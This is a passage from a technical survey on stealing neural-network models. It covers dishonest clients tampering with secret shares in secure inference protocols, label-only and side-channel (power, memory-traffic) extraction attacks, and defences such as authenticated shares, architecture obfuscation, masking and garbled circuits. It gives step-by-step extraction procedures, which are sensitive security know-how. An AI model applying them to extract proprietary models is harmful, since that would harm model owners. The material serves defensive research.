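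Chen and Fan (2022), in *SEEK*, describe the usual exchange. For a patient with the values (3, 1), the first unit of the small network from the opening example receives 2·3 − 1 = 5. Leaving aside that real shares wrap around at a large number, the exchange could go like this:

1. The hospital sends its record in encrypted form. The firm computes an encryption of 5, subtracts a random mask of 40 and returns the result.
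2. The hospital decrypts −35, and the firm keeps 40.
3. Both enter their shares into a small secure computation, which adds them, applies ReLU and splits the result again. With a new mask of 12, the hospital gets −7 and the firm keeps 12.
4. The hospital encrypts −7 and sends it back. The firm adds 12 under encryption and continues with the next layer.

In step 3, the hospital could enter 965 instead of −35, which would raise the unit's input from 5 to 1,005. The hospital could then subtract 1,000 from its new share in step 4. The firm never sees the hospital's shares, so it cannot notice either change.

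For this unit, the two changes cancel. The second unit receives −1, which ReLU would normally turn into 0. Adding 1,000 before the ReLU and subtracting it afterwards lets the −1 pass through unchanged, as if there were no ReLU.

### Removing the ReLUs

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) presents an extraction attack that exploits this weakness. Without its ReLUs, a network is a system of linear equations, which a client can solve once it has enough answers. The paper lists CrypTFlow2, Delphi, Gazelle, SecureML, MiniONN and EzPC among the affected protocols.

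The hospital can also switch a unit off by subtracting 1,000 before the ReLU, and can then set the unit's output to any number it likes. This lets it isolate one layer at a time. Nine queries are enough for the nine numbers in the small network:

| What the hospital does | Inputs | Scores | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches both units off | Any | −2 | Last constant: −2 |
| Same, then adds 1 to the output of h₁ | Any | −1 | Weight of h₁: 1 |
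| Same, then adds 1 to the output of h₂ | Any | 2 | Weight of h₂: 4 |
| Switches h₂ off and removes the ReLU of h₁ | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | −2, 0, −3 | h₁: constant 0, weights 2 and −1 |
| Switches h₁ off and removes the ReLU of h₂ | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2, −2, 6 | h₂: constant 1, weights −1 and 1 |

The hospital now has the firm's actual weights. A hospital that saw only scores could not tell whether the factor of 4 is in the last line or inside h₂, but the dishonest hospital controls the values on both sides of the ReLU, so it can.

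The attack by Lehmkuhl and colleagues needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack at the time that used only the model's answers. The number of queries grows with the number of parameters but not with the network's depth. Chen and Fan give the number as one query for every n parameters, where n is the number of scores in each answer. At that rate, extracting the digit classifier with 100,480 parameters and a single score would take about 100,000 queries, compared with 3 million for the 2020 attack that followed the protocol.

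None of this contradicts the security proofs of the affected protocols, which assume a semi-honest client. Lehmkuhl and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for the server but not for its clients, who are numerous, have different motives and can easily stay anonymous.

### When the client sees only a label

Returning only a label protected models against extraction by honest queries better than other ways of making answers coarser. Chen and Fan show that it gives much less protection against a client who alters its shares.

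In the example, the patient's score is 3 and the hospital sees only "yes". The final comparison also runs on shares, so the hospital can lower the score until the answer is on the edge between yes and no. It then subtracts a number η before the ReLU of h₁ and adds η again afterwards. The unit's output becomes

ReLU(5 − η) + η

which stays at 5 as long as η is at most 5. With η = 6 it is 6, so the score moves off the edge and the hospital notices. By searching for the point where this starts to happen, it learns that the unit's input was 5. For a negative input such as −1, it adds η before the ReLU and finds that nothing changes until η exceeds 1.

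Once the hospital can read these inputs, it can easily recover the weights. It sets all outputs of the previous layer to 0 to read a unit's constant, then sets one output to 1 to read the corresponding weight. Chen and Fan took the idea from safe-error attacks on chips, in which an attacker disturbs a calculation and learns from whether the result changes.

The attack took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter on a PyTorch version of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, and its average error was below 0.03%. The label-only attack by Ito and colleagues, in which the client follows the protocol, needed several thousand times as many queries per parameter.

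| Attack | Client follows the protocol | Client sees | Deepest network tested | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Scores | 4 layers | About 200 |
| Lehmkuhl and colleagues | No | Scores | 10 layers | 1 divided by the number of scores |
| Ito and colleagues, smaller networks | Yes | Labels | 4 hidden layers | About 360,000 |
| Chen and Fan | No | Labels | ResNet-18 | 46 |

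Extracting all of ResNet-18 would still take about 536 million queries. In *Gecko*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite 145 seconds and 1.2 gigabytes for one prediction from the larger ResNet-50 under a recent hybrid protocol. Even if a ResNet-18 prediction took a tenth of that time, running the queries one after another would take more than two centuries. Attackers could work in parallel, since the attack handles each layer separately, but for now small models are much more vulnerable.

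### Making the client keep its shares

Muse is also the name of the protocol that Lehmkuhl and colleagues designed to stop the attack. It extends Delphi, which does most of its cryptographic work before the client's input arrives. Muse attaches a message authentication code, or tag, to each of the client's shares. In the usual form, the firm picks secret numbers α and k and arranges for the hospital to receive, along with its share s, the tag

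t = αs + k

For example, with α = 4 and k = 2, the share 3 has the tag 4 × 3 + 2 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. To change its share to 5, the hospital would need the tag 4 × 5 + 2 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11. Since it doesn't know α, it can only guess the new tag, with a 1 in 11 chance of being right. Real protocols use a far larger modulus, which makes a correct guess much less likely.

The tag alone is not enough because the hospital gets its labels for the garbled ReLU by oblivious transfer, which does not verify that the hospital requested the labels for the tagged number. Muse therefore uses conditional disclosure of secrets, a protocol that gives the hospital the labels only if the number is valid.

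Once the input arrives, Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as an equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. Most of the overhead is in the preparation, where Lehmkuhl and colleagues report about 20 times as much communication.

*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) later cut Muse's communication by a factor of 23 to 29 and ran up to 11.4 times faster, mainly because of a more efficient ReLU step. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) ran whole models 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC, partly by using the garbled circuit only to find a number's sign.

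In *CRISP*, Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) replaced the garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys whose results add up to the right answer. They report up to 94% less communication and up to 43% less delay than SIMC. They also warn against combining SIMC with reusable garbled circuits, because the pointer bits would keep their meaning from run to run and could reveal the intermediate values. This warning does not apply to SIMC with fresh circuits.

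With these repairs available, a firm has little reason to rely on its clients' honesty. As an alternative, Chen and Fan mention running the whole network in one garbled circuit, or under homomorphic encryption that can refresh its own ciphertexts. The client then never handles the values between layers, so it cannot shift them.

### Whether a hidden architecture would help

The protocols under attack make the model's architecture public. According to *Nimbus* (2024), all earlier two-party inference protocols let the client learn it, and *SecMoE* (2026) still treats the whole architecture as public. No experiment seems to have tested these attacks against a hidden architecture, so the effect of hiding it has to be inferred from how the attacks work.

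Withholding the description but keeping the hybrid protocol would achieve little. Fang and colleagues point out that a client can easily distinguish the linear steps from the garbled ones, so it knows which layer is running. It can also work out how many units the layer has from the number of shares it receives.

If the firm added dummy units and dummy layers, the hospital could detect them. Suppose the firm padded the small network's two units to eight. The hospital could switch them all off and add 1 to each output in turn, and the six changes that left the score unchanged would identify the dummies. A dummy layer that only copies its input would also be recognizable, because its extracted weights would be ones and zeros in an obvious pattern. Padding therefore increases the number of queries the attacker needs roughly in proportion to the added size, but it also makes honest clients wait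 for the larger network.

A universal circuit hides the layers completely, but its resistance to altered shares depends on the protocol that runs it. A single garbled circuit has no shares between layers to alter, but this is also true of an ordinary garbled circuit with a public architecture, so the protection doesn't come from hiding the function. If the parties ran the universal circuit on secret-shared bits with only semi-honest security, the hospital could flip its share of any bit and see how the answer was affected. The firm's programming bits would then be exposed to the same kind of attack as the weights in Chen and Fan's work. There would be many more bits than weights, and they might be harder to recover, but the circuit around them would be public.

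Private function evaluation (PFE) can give a dishonest client a new way to learn about the hidden function. In the basic protocol of Katz and Malka, the hospital garbles every gate without knowing the wiring. It could garble one gate so that it always outputs 0, and the firm would not notice while evaluating. By comparing the answer with that of an honest run on the same input, the hospital could learn whether that gate affects the result for that input. To prevent this, the protocol must make the hospital prove that it garbled the gates correctly, in addition to hiding the wiring.

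The closest experiment attacked protocols that hide only the order of a layer's units. In these protocols, the server shuffles the intermediate values and then, to save time, lets the client see them and apply the nonlinear functions itself. Designers considered this safe because one hundred values have about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke the defense while following the protocol.

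The attacking client sends the same prompt many times. Rounding inside the protocol changes each value only slightly, so the client can match values across two shuffles by finding the closest pairs. It then solves linear equations for the weights. The attack took 32,768 queries for the language model Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. At commercial prices for unencrypted queries, extracting either model would cost less than a dollar.

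The copy of GPT-2 initially predicted text much worse than the original, with a perplexity of 47.9 compared with 21.1 (lower is better). Further training for at most six minutes reduced the copy's perplexity to 21.15. The client never learned the true order of the units, but the order does not affect the model's answers.

### Checking queries the firm cannot read

Muse's tags prove that the hospital passed on the numbers it received, but not that its first input describes a real patient. The hospital can still extract the model with well-formed queries. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) gives an example with an encrypted linear model.

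The firm cannot see the inputs, so its simplest defence is to limit the number of queries. Altered shares make any such limit less effective. With ten scores per answer, 10,000 queries of the kind Lehmkuhl and colleagues used would determine about 100,000 weights. Li and colleagues note that query limits were already insufficient in early protocols that showed clients the intermediate values.

The firm could also help only clients whose inputs pass a hidden check. Conditional disclosure of secrets already withholds labels from a client with an invalid tag, and in principle it could also withhold them when a patient's values are impossible. This would stop crude queries, but not an attacker who used realistic records.

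*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) presents a check for a different kind of fraud. In its setting, the firm runs its model on a third party's server, and decryption requires keys from both the firm and the hospital. A server that colludes with the hospital could return the encrypted weights instead of the prediction. The firm would then unknowingly help decrypt its own model, because it isn't allowed to see the result.

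Their remedy relies on one ciphertext holding a long list of numbers. The firm puts test inputs at secret positions in the list and has the server apply a test function whose results the firm already knows. The firm helps decrypt the prediction only if the test results are correct. For a model with 32,000 parameters, the chance of missing the fraud is about 1.5 in 10²⁸, and the tests take up 0.2% of the space for real data. This check lets the firm verify a computation it cannot read, but it does not reveal why the hospital chose its inputs.

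### Whether public components help an extractor

A firm can avoid much of the overhead of encryption by running less of the model on encrypted data. In Gecko, the client runs a public, pretrained image network on its own machine, then encrypts the resulting features and sends them to the firm. The firm applies only a small private predictor to them. A prediction takes 0.4 to 2.2 seconds and at most 10.8 megabytes.

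The risk is that the attacker now only has to copy the small predictor. Wei and colleagues tested this with a classifier for 101 kinds of objects. Their attacker sent up to 6,400 ordinary images and trained a copy on the returned probabilities. Gecko itself was slightly more accurate than a conventionally built model, but its copy reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the copy of the conventional model. Attackers who reused Gecko's public network unchanged did worse, reaching 83.4%, and those who also reused its exact method of compressing the features reached only 55.8%.

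The accuracy of an attacker's copy depends heavily on what the firm makes public. Gecko uses features from many layers of the public network. When Wei and colleagues used only features from the last layer, copies were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate for budgets of 200 to 5,000 queries. They also tested a design modelled on PrivDNN, which encrypts a few important neurons and exposes the other weights. With 5,000 queries, the exposed weights raised the attacker's accuracy by 43 to 44 points. This supports the doubt about whether a loss of accuracy without the encrypted neurons is good evidence of secrecy.

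Wei and colleagues assume that the client computes its features honestly from a real image, and they exclude specially chosen features. This matters because Gecko's main predictor is linear. A dishonest client could send a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, then read off the weights for that position up to an offset common to all classes. With 104,000 features, about 104,000 queries would extract all 10.5 million weights. At 2.2 seconds per query, this would take less than three days.

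Even a client that follows the protocol knows its own features and can convert the returned probabilities into linear equations. The experiment's 6,400 queries give far too few equations for the 104,000 unknowns per class, which may be why reusing the public parts did not help. With enough varied images, such a client could solve for the predictor's behaviour on real inputs.

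## What side channels reveal about a neural network, and attempts to disguise it

An attacker can also copy a model by measuring the machine that runs it. The risk is greatest when the firm installs its classifier on a device in the hospital, where someone can hold a probe to the chip, or on a rented server shared with other customers.

### How a trace gives away layers and weights

A neural network performs the same steps in the same order for every input, so its traces have a regular pattern. On a simple chip that does one multiplication at a time, the trace of the small network from the opening example would show two bursts of two multiplications for its hidden units and a third burst for the score. The number of bursts gives the number of units, and the length of a burst gives the number of inputs to that unit.

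Different kinds of layer also put different loads on the machine. A convolution applies a few weights at many positions of an image, so it does a lot of arithmetic for every weight it reads. A fully connected layer uses each weight only once, so it spends relatively more time reading memory. *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) measured the image classifier AlexNet running on a GPU and found that each type of layer had its own combination of computing time, memory reads and memory writes. Among activation functions, a sigmoid takes longer than ReLU because it needs an exponential and a division, while ReLU needs only a comparison.

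To find the weights, the attacker uses the fact that a chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it handles, for instance on how many 1s a number has in binary. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a secret weight that is either 3 or 5. The attacker enters known inputs and predicts the number of 1s in each product:

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Number of 1s | Product if the weight is 5 | Number of 1s |
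|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 = 1001 | 2 | 15 = 1111 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 = 1111 | 4 | 25 = 11001 | 3 |
| 11 | 33 = 100001 | 2 | 55 = 110111 | 5 |

If more 1s mean more power and the chip draws the most for input 5, the weight is 3. Real traces are noisy, so the attacker records many of them, calculates how well each candidate's predictions correlate with the measured power, and keeps the best candidate. Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can predict the running sum for each candidate for the second weight, and so on. Because the attacker recovers the weights one at a time, they test only 256 candidates for each 8-bit weight instead of every combination of weights.

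Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu point out in *MaskedNet* (2020) that the attacker has to know the inputs but not the outputs. Returning only a label therefore does not hinder the attack. Limiting the number of runs still helps, because every trace requires a run, but the attacker can use the same traces to find many weights.

### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

The founding experiment was *CSI NN*, which Lejla Batina, Shivam Bhasin and others published in 2019. They measured the electromagnetic radiation of 8-bit and 32-bit microcontrollers, the small processors found in many everyday devices. According to *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022), Batina's team used these measurements to work out the number of layers in a neural network and the size of each. The team could also identify an activation function by comparing its running time with those of known functions.

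DeepSniffer, which Xing Hu and others presented in 2020, infers a network's architecture from its memory traffic on a GPU. The attacker first runs many random networks on the same type of GPU and records how long each operation takes and how much data it reads and writes. The attacker then uses these records to train a predictor that infers a network's sequence of layers from the same kind of measurements. Finally, the attacker works out the layers' sizes from the volume of memory traffic, since each layer's output is the next layer's input.

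Researchers measure the result by the layer error rate (LER):

LER = ED(L, L*) / |L*|

L is the recovered sequence of layers, L* is the true one, and |L*| is its length. ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If a network has four layers and the attacker recovers those four plus one extra, the LER is 1/4, or 0.25. The LER can exceed 1 if the recovered sequence is much too long.

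*NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) reports an average LER of 0.08 for DeepSniffer. Adding 5% to 30% random noise to the signals raised it only to 0.16.

Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, tested how much the attack improves when the attacker sees more. They trained five predictors of this kind for each level of access, using thousands of random networks on two Nvidia GPUs. Their LERs on new networks were:

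| What the attacker sees | Networks for small images, GTX 1660 | Networks for large images, RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of each operation | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Running time and memory traffic | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Running time, memory traffic and cache use | 0.00 to 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

These figures come from Nvidia's own profiling software, which measures more accurately than a real side channel would. They are therefore the best case for an attacker, who in practice would have to cope with noise or get access to the profiler.

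Researchers have since attacked many other devices. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on ordinary processors, GPUs and reprogrammable chips, including BarraCUDA, which targets the weights on GPUs in edge devices. It also cites TPUXtract (2025) as a way to obtain a network's layers, activation functions and number of units.

In their own recent measurements, they ran a small network on an unprotected ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and the program, chooses the inputs and measures the chip's power consumption. With at most 50,000 power traces, they recovered 34 of the 35 weights they targeted, assuming for each weight that the attacker had already found the earlier ones.

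Hardware that does many operations at once is harder to attack because their power use is mixed together. Dubey and colleagues tested a chip that adds up to 1,024 numbers in parallel. They needed about 45,000 power traces to identify a group of four weights with 99.99% confidence, even though each weight was only one bit. A data-centre GPU does far more at once, and outsiders can rarely attach a probe to it, so attacks that recover weights from power use mainly threaten on-device models.

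### Why disguising the program is not enough

Tools such as FlatD make a compiled network harder to read, but the program still has to multiply the inputs by the weights. An attacker who measures its power consumption doesn't need to understand the code. Ordinary compilation doesn't disguise the power trace either. Li and colleagues had a compiler search for the fastest way to run a layer, using 200, 400 and 800 trials, and it produced the same schedule each time.

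Cryptographers had already seen this problem in white-box cryptography, which is meant to protect a secret key inside software on a user's own device. A typical design merges the key into large lookup tables and scrambles the values that pass between them. In 2016 Joppe Bos and others attacked such programs without first working out what the tables meant. They recorded the memory accesses and data of many runs, treated these records like power traces, and correlated them with the values they would expect for each guess at part of the key. This revealed the keys of several published designs. The attack worked because the scrambling was the same in every run, so the scrambled values still depended on the key in a consistent way.

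A fixed disguise for a network has the same weakness. If the firm moves a factor from one layer to the next, the attacker measures the altered weights, which work just as well as the originals.

Measuring a machine that runs a perfect virtual black box would reveal nothing new, because an attacker who holds the obfuscated program can already calculate every value the machine handles during a run. The practical disguises for neural networks don't have this guarantee.

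### Changing the layers that run

NeurObfuscator changes the calculation itself, so that the trace shows a different architecture. Four of its techniques change the apparent sequence of layers without changing the answers:

- Layer deepening inserts a layer that does nothing. The outputs of h₁ and h₂ can pass through a second ReLU unchanged, because ReLU(ReLU(z)) = ReLU(z).
- Layer skipping inserts a layer whose weights are all zero and adds its output to the existing values.
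- Layer branching splits one layer into two or four smaller ones and combines their results.
- Selective fusion stops the compiler from merging small steps, such as ReLU, into the layer before them.

Four others change the apparent size of a layer. One duplicates units. In the opening example, the machine could compute h₂ twice and use h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₂ − 2 as the score. The other three enlarge filters with zeros, add zeros to a result, or change how the GPU divides a calculation.

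Branching a layer into two adds 21% to 27% to its running time, and inserting an all-zero layer adds 70% to 130%, so NeurObfuscator uses these techniques selectively. It searches for a good combination with a genetic algorithm, which starts with 16 random combinations and scores each by the LER of a simulated attack and by how closely the network's running time matches the user's budget. The algorithm then keeps the better combinations, recombines them and makes random changes. The scores settle after about 20 generations.

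NeurObfuscator raised the LER for ResNet-18 from almost zero to 2.44, a difference of 44 edits for a network with 18 layers, while adding 2% to the running time. In a separate test with the same increase, it made a layer with 64 inputs and 128 outputs look to the attacker like one with 207 inputs and 93 outputs.

The LER of 2.44 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares the attacker's result with the original network, not with the disguised network that actually ran. An attacker who identified every disguised layer correctly would therefore have a high LER. The attacker in these tests was also unprepared for the disguise, because the predictors had been trained only on undisguised networks.

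### Learning to undo the disguise

Ahmadi and colleagues used NeurObfuscator's public code to build an attack on it, NeuroUnlock. The attack first uses an ordinary predictor to infer the disguised sequence of layers from the trace. A second model then translates this sequence into the original one. They trained the second model on pairs of disguised and original sequences, which they made by running NeurObfuscator on random networks.

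NeuroUnlock reduced the average LER from 0.62 to 0.20 on 200 random networks that the translator had not seen, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on four standard image classifiers. Once trained, the architecture recovered for one of these classifiers, VGG-11, was only 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the original. The attack requires privileged access to the GPU, so it is better suited to someone who controls the device than to an ordinary cloud customer.

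Ahmadi and colleagues also used the recovered architecture to find small image changes that fool the original network. These changes succeeded 51.7% of the time on average, compared with 0.3% for the disguised architecture. But changes prepared on ResNet-34, a well-chosen public network, succeeded 88% of the time without any side channel.

They proposed a replacement called ReDLock, which decides at random whether to apply branching, deepening and skipping to each layer. It makes 20 disguised versions and keeps the one with the highest LER. This left less of a pattern for the translator to learn, and the average LER on random networks fell only from 0.74 to 0.60. But both figures are below the level of about 1 that Ahmadi and colleagues consider necessary for safety, and the disguised networks took about twice as long to run as the originals.

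### Making the layers look alike

DNN-Alias uses the same techniques to make the layers of a network look alike. Its genetic algorithm searches for a disguise that reduces the standard deviation of running time, memory reads and memory writes across the operations in the trace. If all the operations looked the same, a predictor could not tell a convolution from a fully connected layer. Unlike NeurObfuscator, DNN-Alias does not need a simulated attack to choose its disguise.

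The results for the same four standard networks were:

| Defence | Extra running time | Average LER of the ordinary attack | Average LER after NeuroUnlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.05 | Not applicable |
| NeurObfuscator | 37% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock | About 100% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DNN-Alias | About 40% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

DNN-Alias clearly does best by this measure, but its protection might not last. In Ahmadi and colleagues' example, it lowered the standard deviation of the running times by only 32%, so considerable differences remained. The disguised networks also differed very little from the originals, with an average LER of 0.1 between them. The protection therefore depends on the predictor's mistakes, and an attacker with a better predictor would recover almost the original architecture.

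NeuroUnlock also helped the attacker less than one would expect from the LER. The copy of VGG-11 made after NeuroUnlock was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the original. Image changes prepared on the copy fooled the original 51% of the time, about the same as the average against NeurObfuscator.

Each defence was tested against the attacks known at the time. NeurObfuscator withstood predictors like DeepSniffer's, but a year later it was vulnerable to NeuroUnlock, an attack designed for it that was effective because it trained on NeurObfuscator's own output. DNN-Alias has withstood NeuroUnlock to some extent, but its threat model assumes that the attacker does not have DNN-Alias and so cannot train on its output.

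### What a stolen architecture is worth

A disguise can fail even when it hides the original architecture well, because the one the attacker sees may be just as good. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a network with 77.2% accuracy was disguised as a very different architecture. That architecture reached 93.02% when trained from scratch, so a thief would have got a better design than the owner's.

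ObfuNAS searches for the disguise that most lowers the accuracy of the thief's model within a limit on extra computation. This accuracy is measured assuming that the thief extracts the disguised architecture perfectly and can train it as well as the owner could. One of the best techniques adds shortcuts between layers and multiplies their values by zero, so the owner's answers don't change. A thief who trains the network with working shortcuts will find it harder to get an accurate model.

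For three networks from a public collection, the results without a limit on extra computation were:

| Owner's accuracy | Thief's accuracy, NeurObfuscator's disguise | Thief's accuracy, ObfuNAS's disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 84.61% | 87.11% | 82.65% |
| 89.63% | 91.73% | 87.02% |
| 93.67% | 93.53% | 92.94% |

ObfuNAS added at most 14% more computation to these networks, while NeurObfuscator's disguises required up to five times as much computation as the original. The comparison left out NeurObfuscator's changes to compilation and scheduling. On eight networks for the larger ImageNet collection, ObfuNAS made the thief's model at most 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the owner's, and in three cases the thief's model was slightly more accurate.

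Zhou and colleagues argue that even one percentage point of accuracy matters a lot in architecture search, so these losses make extraction pointless. That may be true for a firm that sells architectures, but a competitor who wants a working classifier would probably accept 87% instead of 89.6%. A thief who suspects that some shortcuts are fake could also train the network without them and keep whichever version is more accurate.

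### Splitting values into random shares

Masking protects the weights by randomizing the numbers that the chip handles in each run. It splits a value into random shares, as hybrid protocols do, but a single device processes both shares. Suppose the chip multiplies the test value 3 by the weight 2. It draws a random number, say 10, and splits 3 into 10 and −7. It multiplies each share by 2 and gets 20 and −14, which add up to 6. In the next run it uses a different random number, as a garbler draws new labels. An attacker who predicts the chip's power use from the product 6 finds no correlation with the measured power, because the chip handles only the shares.

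Addition and multiplication by a weight can be computed on each share separately, but activation functions cannot. If 6 is split into the shares 20 and −14, applying ReLU to each share and adding the results gives 20, whereas ReLU(6) is 6. Dubey and colleagues used a network whose units output only the sign of their sum, and built a circuit that finds this sign without adding the two shares directly. The circuit processes the shares bit by bit and hides every carry with a fresh random bit.

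Dubey and colleagues also found a leak that does not occur in most masked ciphers, because numbers in those ciphers wrap around at a fixed limit. When the chip subtracts a random number between 0 and 255 from a pixel's value, the result is positive about 75% of the time if the value is above 128, and about 25% of the time if the pixel is darker. The sign of this result, called a share, therefore reveals something about the pixel's brightness. The researchers computed the sign with special gates that draw nearly constant power, but after about 40,000 traces an attacker could still tell a positive share from a negative one.

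Their attack succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but failed even with 100,000 when they were on. A more advanced attack, which looks for the combined effect of both shares, succeeded against the activation function after about 3,700 traces. Splitting values into more shares would make such attacks harder, but would also require more computation. The two-share version already needed 2.3 times as many clock cycles as the unprotected design and 2.7 times as many of the chip's logic elements.

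Masking does not hide the architecture. A masked layer with 100 units still takes longer than one with 10, and an attacker can still count the layers. Dubey and colleagues assume that the architecture is public and protect only the weights and other learned numbers. A firm that wanted to hide the architecture as well would have to combine masking with a way to disguise the layers, and accept the overhead of both.

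### Skipping multiplications at random

Masking adds overhead, so designers have looked for protection with less of it. MACPruning, which Ruyi Ding and others presented in 2025, is an approximate method that divides the pixels of an image into important and unimportant ones. The first layer always processes the important pixels but skips each unimportant one with a certain probability. This shifts the remaining multiplications to different times in every run. The attacker also doesn't know which pixels contributed to the running sum, so they can't predict the power consumption correctly. In theory, the number of traces they need grows exponentially.

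Casalino and colleagues broke this defence by sorting the traces before analysing them. The program takes a different path for an important pixel, an unimportant pixel that it processes, and one that it skips. Each path leaves a pattern with its own length and shape in the trace. Their attack has four steps:

1. Find the three patterns, using knowledge of the program and the chip.
2. Search every trace for the patterns to determine what happened to each pixel.
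3. Remove the skipped pixels from the corresponding input image, so that the predicted sums are correct again.
4. Cut out the parts of the trace that belong to important pixels and join them in order, so that the same multiplication appears at the same place in every trace.

They then looked for correlations in the usual way. The protected layer of their test network had five units with 32 inputs each, and they targeted 25 important and 10 unimportant weights. An ordinary attack with 50,000 traces found 3 of the important weights. With sorting, the attack found 24 from the same traces. The attack on the unprotected network had also missed the remaining one, so MACPruning no longer gave the important weights any measurable protection.

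The attack also recovered all 10 unimportant weights, which Casalino and colleagues had not expected. A weight can still affect this chip's power consumption during the next multiplication. Each unimportant weight came directly before an important one, so the traces contained information about both. A designer who considered only the program would not have noticed this leak.

Ding and others had not released their program, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. A better version might avoid the three different paths, but Casalino and colleagues argue that processing a pixel would still look different from skipping it. An attacker could compare many runs and mark the pixels that the program never skips as important. If the program skips unimportant pixels half the time, the chance that it processes a particular one in all 20 runs is about one in a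 million. Casalino and colleagues did not test such a version. A program could replace each skipped multiplication with a dummy one that looks the same, but it would then lose the time saved by skipping.

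## Whether a garbled network resists side channels on the evaluator's device

Masking randomises the values a chip handles, but the chip still contains the weights. With a garbled circuit, the evaluator's device receives only random-looking labels and encrypted tables, so probing it should reveal nothing useful. The theoretical argument for this is strong, but it covers only devices that meet certain conditions.

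### The argument and its conditions

Suppose the firm garbles its classifier on its own server, and the hospital evaluates it on a chip that an attacker can measure. The argument has four steps:

1. The chip holds only the garbled circuit F, the garbled input X and the decoding table d.
2. If the garbling scheme is private over Φ, a simulator that knows only y and Φ(f) can make up a triple that no efficient test can tell from the real (F, X, d).
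3. The trace T depends only on these data and on noise N that has nothing to do with f. If L stands for the chip's physical behaviour, then T = L(F, X, d, N).
4. A trace of the real run therefore looks the same as a trace of the made-up one, and reveals nothing about f beyond y and Φ(f).

The last step works because anyone who could tell the two traces apart could also win the privacy game by loading the triple they were given onto an identical chip and measuring it. If the attacker is the hospital, it doesn't even need a probe, because it already has F, X and d and could calculate every value on the chip from them.

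Unlike masking, this protection holds even if the attacker sees every bit on the chip. Collecting many traces helps the attacker little, because an advantage of ε in one run grows to at most qε in q runs. If ε is 2⁻⁸⁰, two million traces raise it to at most about 2⁻⁵⁹.

The argument fails if any of these conditions is not met:

- The chip must not do the garbling, because a garbler handles both labels of every wire and knows which stands for 1.
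- Every run needs a fresh garbling. Otherwise a label keeps its meaning from run to run, and an attacker can correlate it with known inputs, as in the attacks on white-box cryptography.
- The number and order of the chip's steps must follow from Φ(f) and the garbled data, which is why TinyGarble always runs for the maximum number of steps.
- The chip must not decode any secret except y. If it turned labels back into weights or instructions, it would handle values that the simulator cannot produce.

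### One-time programs

The idea of using garbled circuits against side channels goes back to *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008), which proposed a program that its user can run only once, on an input of their choice. The user must learn no more than a simulator could compute from a single query for f(x) and the program's running time and memory use on that input. The definition therefore permits the running time and memory use to leak.

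Software alone cannot achieve this, because the user could copy it and run the copy. The firm therefore sends the garbled circuit with one small device for each input bit. These devices, called one-time memories, replace oblivious transfer. Each holds its bit's two labels, k₀ and k₁, and a marker set to 0. When the hospital enters its bit b, the device checks that the marker is 0, changes it to 1 and outputs the label k_b. After that it returns only an error.

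The device never reads the label the hospital did not choose, not even to erase it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore need to assume only that the memory cells it never reads stay secret and that nobody can reset the marker. Any cell the device does read may leak immediately.

They also considered a shielded processor that would fetch encrypted instructions, decrypt them and execute them. They rejected it partly because such a processor uses its secret key at every step. If each step may leak the bits it touches, an attacker soon learns the key and can decrypt the whole program.

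A one-time program also gives the hospital the garbled circuit before it has chosen its input, so the construction needs adaptive security. To handle this, Goldwasser and colleagues mask every output bit with random bits spread over all the one-time memories, so the hospital cannot read any of the output until it has entered its whole input.

For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each prediction would use up 6,272 of these devices. They are much simpler than a smartcard, but according to the blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022), the required hardware does not exist. The post describes an attempt to build one-time programs with hardware that phones and cloud services already contain.

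### The first hardware and its overhead

Järvinen, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *Garbled Circuits for Leakage-Resilience*, built the first hardware for evaluating one-time programs in 2010. They divide the work into three stages:

- A trusted component exchanges the input bits for labels. This could be a set of one-time memories, a smartcard or the security chip found in many PCs.
- An untrusted chip evaluates the garbled circuit. The attacker may watch this stage and even tamper with it.
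- A final stage checks the output labels and decodes them. The attacker may watch but not interfere.

Tampering with the second stage does not help the attacker, because only a correct evaluation produces a valid output label. Järvinen and colleagues state that evaluation reveals nothing but the output, even if an attacker can observe it. They mention that a universal circuit could also hide the function.

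Their test function was the encryption standard AES, with the key as the garbler's private input. They used an FPGA, a chip whose logic a designer can reconfigure. The results for one 16-byte block were:

| | Unprotected AES | Garbled AES |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.15 microseconds | 144 milliseconds |
| Logic cells | 2,418 | 6,252 |
| Garbled tables | None | 338 kilobytes |

The garbled version was about 950,000 times slower, whereas one conventional countermeasure the paper cites made AES about four times slower. About half of the chip's logic went into a unit that computes SHA-256, the hash function used to open the garbled tables. Even so, reading and writing memory took 84% of the running time.

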